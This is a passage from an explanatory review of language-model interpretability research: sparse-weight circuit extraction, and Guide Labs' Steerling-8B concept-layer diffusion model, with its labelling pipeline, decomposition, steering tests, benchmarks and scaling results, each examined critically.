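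About 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as explained, so they conclude that the great majority of all weights in the sparse models have an explanation. That conclusion would hold even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. By the strict test, 85% of the weights that affect the model's predictions are unexplained. Some of these may have a clear role that the short programs cannot express, such as responding anywhere inside an open string.

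Like the descriptions of neurons in mixture-of-experts models, a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not which prediction it changes or how.

### Attempts to reach larger models

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from scratch. They approximate each weight matrix of a trained dense model as the product of two matrices with many zeros:

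W ≈ A × B

The values between A and B are the nodes of a circuit. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero weights lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights had about the same loss, 3.45, but used more than 100 times as much text.

The two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch left its score almost unchanged or improved it, while the new method's circuits passed the necessity test.

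The models in this comparison were much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues. Both had 26.8 million non-zero weights, about a third as many as the dense matrices they replaced, so the result may not hold when only one weight in a hundred or a thousand remains. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices. They warn against assuming that each node has a single meaning or works independently of the others.

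Another approach is to make only the attention sparse. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers fine-tuned a trained language model until each attention head attended only to specific tokens, while performance stayed close to the original. This makes it easier to see where information comes from, but the connections between neurons remain dense. For models with sparse weights throughout, Barez and colleagues still consider it a challenge to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

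## Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer

Gao and colleagues made individual connections easier to trace, but only in small models. Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, leaves most of its network opaque and adds a layer of concepts just before the output. Its developer, Guide Labs, describes it in the release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues explain how they built it and argue that interpretability doesn't have to involve greater trade-offs as models grow.

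Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, far more than earlier concept-bottleneck language models. For CB-LLM, published in 2025, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had ChatGPT define concepts for particular datasets. Those for news articles covered categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such sets high in quality but much too narrow for a model that learns from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. But nobody can check Steerling-8B's much larger set by hand, so the model depends on automatic labels.

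### How Atlas labels the training text

Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce the labels. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter language model, then wrote tags for each chunk. For example, it tagged a passage about finding rare Pokémon with its topic (video games), its type (informational guide) and its tone (neutral).

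This produced about 14 million different tags. Atlas sorted them into 80,000 clusters to group similar tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". It then discarded about 17,000 of the clusters because they made little sense. The Mistral model named the rest, and Atlas merged near-duplicates. Nearly all of the final 33,732 concepts are topics, but about 80 describe tone.

A smaller model then learned to choose concepts from this list and labelled about 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B's training uses these labels as ground truth, although many are only loosely related to the text. On new chunks, the Mistral model rated the chosen concepts 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means moderately present and 2 means tangentially related. The same model had written the original tags and names, so it may also have missed its own mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that such errors can matter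 a great deal if they follow a pattern.

Madsen and colleagues tested the names with people. For each of 100 concepts, participants saw a list of words that were unusually common in chunks with that label, measured by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "paperback" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about publishing but 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200. Nine participants named the concepts from these word lists and rated how recognisable each concept was. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%.

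Eight participants then rated different names for 34 concepts without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names of related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so participants weren't approving every plausible name. This is good evidence that Atlas can name a group of words, but the word lists came from labelled text and not from the model, so the ratings are not evidence about Steerling-8B's internal values.

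### How the model writes

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 placeholder tokens, called masks, and predicts a token for each one. It fills in the position where it is most confident, makes new predictions for the others, and repeats this until the block is full. Then it starts the next block. Each position can use information from anywhere in its own block and from earlier blocks, but not later ones. Madsen and colleagues call this causal diffusion.

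Steerling-8B uses diffusion partly because it helps with explanations. Erasure tests usually give a model an input unlike any it has processed before. Steerling-8B was trained to restore text with random tokens masked, so an erasure test can mask a word and still give the model the kind of input it was trained on.

### From one word back to its concepts

At each masked position, the network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would use h directly to calculate a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

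h = named + unnamed + residual

The named part is a weighted sum:

named = sum over i of k_i · K_i

Here k_i is the strength of concept i, between 0 and 1, and K_i is the concept's direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns. In its final form, the model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts. The unnamed part works the same way, but uses the 128 strongest of 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels during training. The residual is what remains of h.

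The final step is linear, so each part makes a separate contribution to a token's score. If W_y is the list of output weights for token y, then

score of y = named · W_y + unnamed · W_y + residual · W_y

Suppose the model completes "The novel is now out in" with "paperback". One of its named concepts is "academic and commercial publishing". If this concept has a strength of 0.9 and would add 5 points to "paperback" at full strength, it contributes 4.5 points. If the other named concepts add 1.0, the unnamed concepts 3.0 and the residual 1.2, the total is 9.7, and the explanation would list publishing first. Steerling-8B normally adds up these contributions over a whole chunk.

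Most of the training labels apply to a chunk, not to a word. To compare its predictions with them, the model combines a concept's strengths at the masked positions t:

strength in chunk = 1 − product over t of (1 − k_t)

Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three positions give 0.6 in any order. The model therefore doesn't learn from these labels which word a concept belongs to, and an explanation of a single word may be less reliable than an explanation of a chunk.

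### Why the contributions always add up

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this breakdown is exact, but they note in an appendix that the residual is defined by subtraction, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) sets out the same calculation in numbered steps, which end by removing the concept information from the hidden state and then adding it back.

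If the model had given the publishing concept a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.9 for the same hidden state, the concept's contribution would fall from 4.5 to 2.5, but the residual's would rise from 1.2 to 3.2. The total would still be 9.7, and the model would still write "paperback". The contributions would also add up exactly to the total if every concept had a random direction. A concept's strength changes the output only if someone edits it and keeps the residual fixed.

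Training gives the breakdown some meaning. It randomly drops some of the residual, and for much of training it sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with those from Atlas. Both steps encourage the output weights to use the concepts. A penalty also trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct whatever the named ones leave out. The concepts could not fully replace the residual, since a smaller model trained without it had an accuracy of about 31% on one benchmark instead of 36%.

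To estimate how much of a prediction passes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues calculate

concept contribution = (|N| + |U|) / (|N| + |U| + |R|)

where N, U and R are the points that the named, unnamed and residual parts add to the token's score. The average was 0.876 for the base model, which leaves about 12% for the residual. The "paperback" example gives the same figure, since (5.5 + 3.0) / 9.7 = 0.876. But so would 0.5 points from named concepts and 8.0 from unnamed ones. The paper gives no separate figure for the named concepts, so we don't know how much of a typical prediction a person could read.

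The absolute values can also understate the residual's importance. If the concepts add 10 and −9 points and the residual adds 1, the residual supplies half of the total of 2, but the concept contribution is 95%. A more direct test would remove the residual from the finished model, then the unnamed concepts as well, and count how many predictions stay the same. Madsen and colleagues don't report such a test.

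### The formal definition of inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define an explanation as faithful with respect to a particular set of interventions, such as masking a word or changing a concept's strength. It must predict the effects of these interventions, and training must have prepared the model for them. If Δ is the actual change in a token's score and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts in advance, the first requirement is

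|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the permitted error. A model is inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet both requirements and three others. The table gives all five, with the evidence for Steerling-8B.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explained values are part of the computation | The design, although the residual cancels changes in concept strength |
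| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effects of interventions | The design, with no numerical test |
| Validity | Training covers these interventions | Training with masks and, later, with added concepts |
| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes its value | AI ratings averaging 3.77 out of 5 |
| Coverage | The explained values account for at least a set share of the prediction | 0.876 for named and unnamed concepts together |

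Agreement is easy to achieve for edits in the final layer. If a user lowers the "publishing" concept from 0.9 to 0.5 and keeps everything else fixed, the score for "paperback" falls by exactly 2 points. It would fall by the same amount even if the concept had nothing to do with publishing, so whether the explanation is useful depends mostly on interpretation and coverage. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point about leakage. A concept named "sports" that also encodes gender can meet the first three conditions but fail on interpretation.

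The evidence that the concepts are interpretable is limited. The Mistral model produced the ratings in the table by judging whether the words that each concept promotes most strongly match its name. A rating of 4 means that most of them do. The ratings don't show whether the concept is active in the right places.

Another metric measures how well the model's concept strengths match the Atlas labels. The reported error of 0.002 is very weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. A model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would have an error of about 0.0023 if each chunk had about eight labels, as in the test of the labelling model.

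### Tests of attribution and steering

Steerling-8B also scores how much each input word affected the output. Formally, a word's importance is the change in the output score when a mask replaces the word. In practice, the model uses integrated gradients, which moves gradually from the mask to the word and adds up the effects. Training uses masks and words but not mixtures of the two, so it covers only the ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues say it covers the whole path. They report no erasure test of the scores.

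To connect an output to training data, the system searches the 11 billion chunks for similar text. In a test with 1,000 of these chunks, the original chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The test shows that the search works, but not that the retrieved text influenced the output. Madsen and colleagues explicitly claim only that the retrieved text is similar to the output.

They tested concepts more directly by steering, which adds a concept's direction to the hidden state in several layers. The model does this only at positions that are still masked, which helps preserve the quality of the text, according to Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*. For each of 72 random concepts, the Mistral model gave the new text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the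 two, which is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before further training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced text that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Before further training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The researchers then trained the model to activate an added concept and to favour words typical of it. In a separate comparison, this training raised the quality rating from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept rating only from 1.208 to 1.244. After all the further training, steering still had a slightly lower combined score than the earlier model with a simple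 prompt.

These results show that the concept directions can change what the model writes. They are weaker evidence that its ordinary predictions depend on the same concepts, because the model was trained specifically to respond to steering.

### Accuracy against other open models

Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. The extra training also repaired damage from the second half of the main run, when the training text had too many masks and the model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell.

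Madsen and colleagues compared the base model with six open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows four of them. LLaDA is a diffusion model, like the base model.

| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 70.3 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 64.2 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
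| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.9 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.4 | 48.2 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.3 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 53.1 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 44.4 | 17.4 | 70.3 | 48.7 | 67.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 31.4 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| Average | 51.6 | 49.3 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 11% below the mean of all six models (57.8), which fits the claim of "within approximately 10%", but it is 23% below that of OLMo 2, the best of the six. The largest gap is 27.5 points on ARC-Challenge, where OLMo 2's score is so far above all the others that a difference in testing may be partly responsible. LLaDA leads Steerling-8B by 25.9 points on GSM8K, 23.4 on MATH and 19.5 on MMLU.

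Steerling-8B has a higher average score than DeepSeek 7B and Llama 2 7B, but without GSM8K its average would be slightly below theirs. The instruction-following version compared less well, averaging 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, against 45.4 for five other models.

### What the concept layer costs as models grow

The other open models differ in their data and design as well as in computation, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy the concept layer costs. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the layer, including both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right ones. For each amount of computation C, they estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach, and fitted

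lowest loss = a · C^α

For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it. Ten times as much computation would therefore reduce the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. Left-to-right models showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

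The offset is in the exponent, so in these fits the loss of models with concepts catches up as computation increases. Some of this catching up is probably temporary. The list of concepts is the same for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that soon disappears as models get larger.

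The amounts of computation listed for the small models differ by a factor of only 17 without concepts and 31 with them, although the researchers describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the small models, and there is no matching eight-billion-parameter model without the concept layer. Any estimate of how much the concept layer reduces performance at this size is therefore an extrapolation. Steerling-8B's own loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

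All four interpretability metrics improved with more computation in the small models, but predictions for Steerling-8B were less consistent. One metric measures the overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and lower values are better. A fit based on computation alone predicted 2.16, and a fit based on model size and training tokens predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, rising to 2.86 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

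### Who has tested the explanations

Madsen and colleagues had participants name and rate concepts, but they report no experiment in which people used Steerling-8B's explanations, for example to predict the model's output, find its mistakes or make decisions with its help. The explanations may also be hard to use. Each token can have 160 concepts (32 named and 128 unnamed), while Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that an explanation should have at most 32. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that offers the explanations to invited users, which would make an experiment on their use easier to run.

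All the measurements come from Guide Labs, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company has repeated them. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The post doesn't test this, but outside researchers can, because Guide Labs has released both versions of the model with the files needed for attribution and steering.
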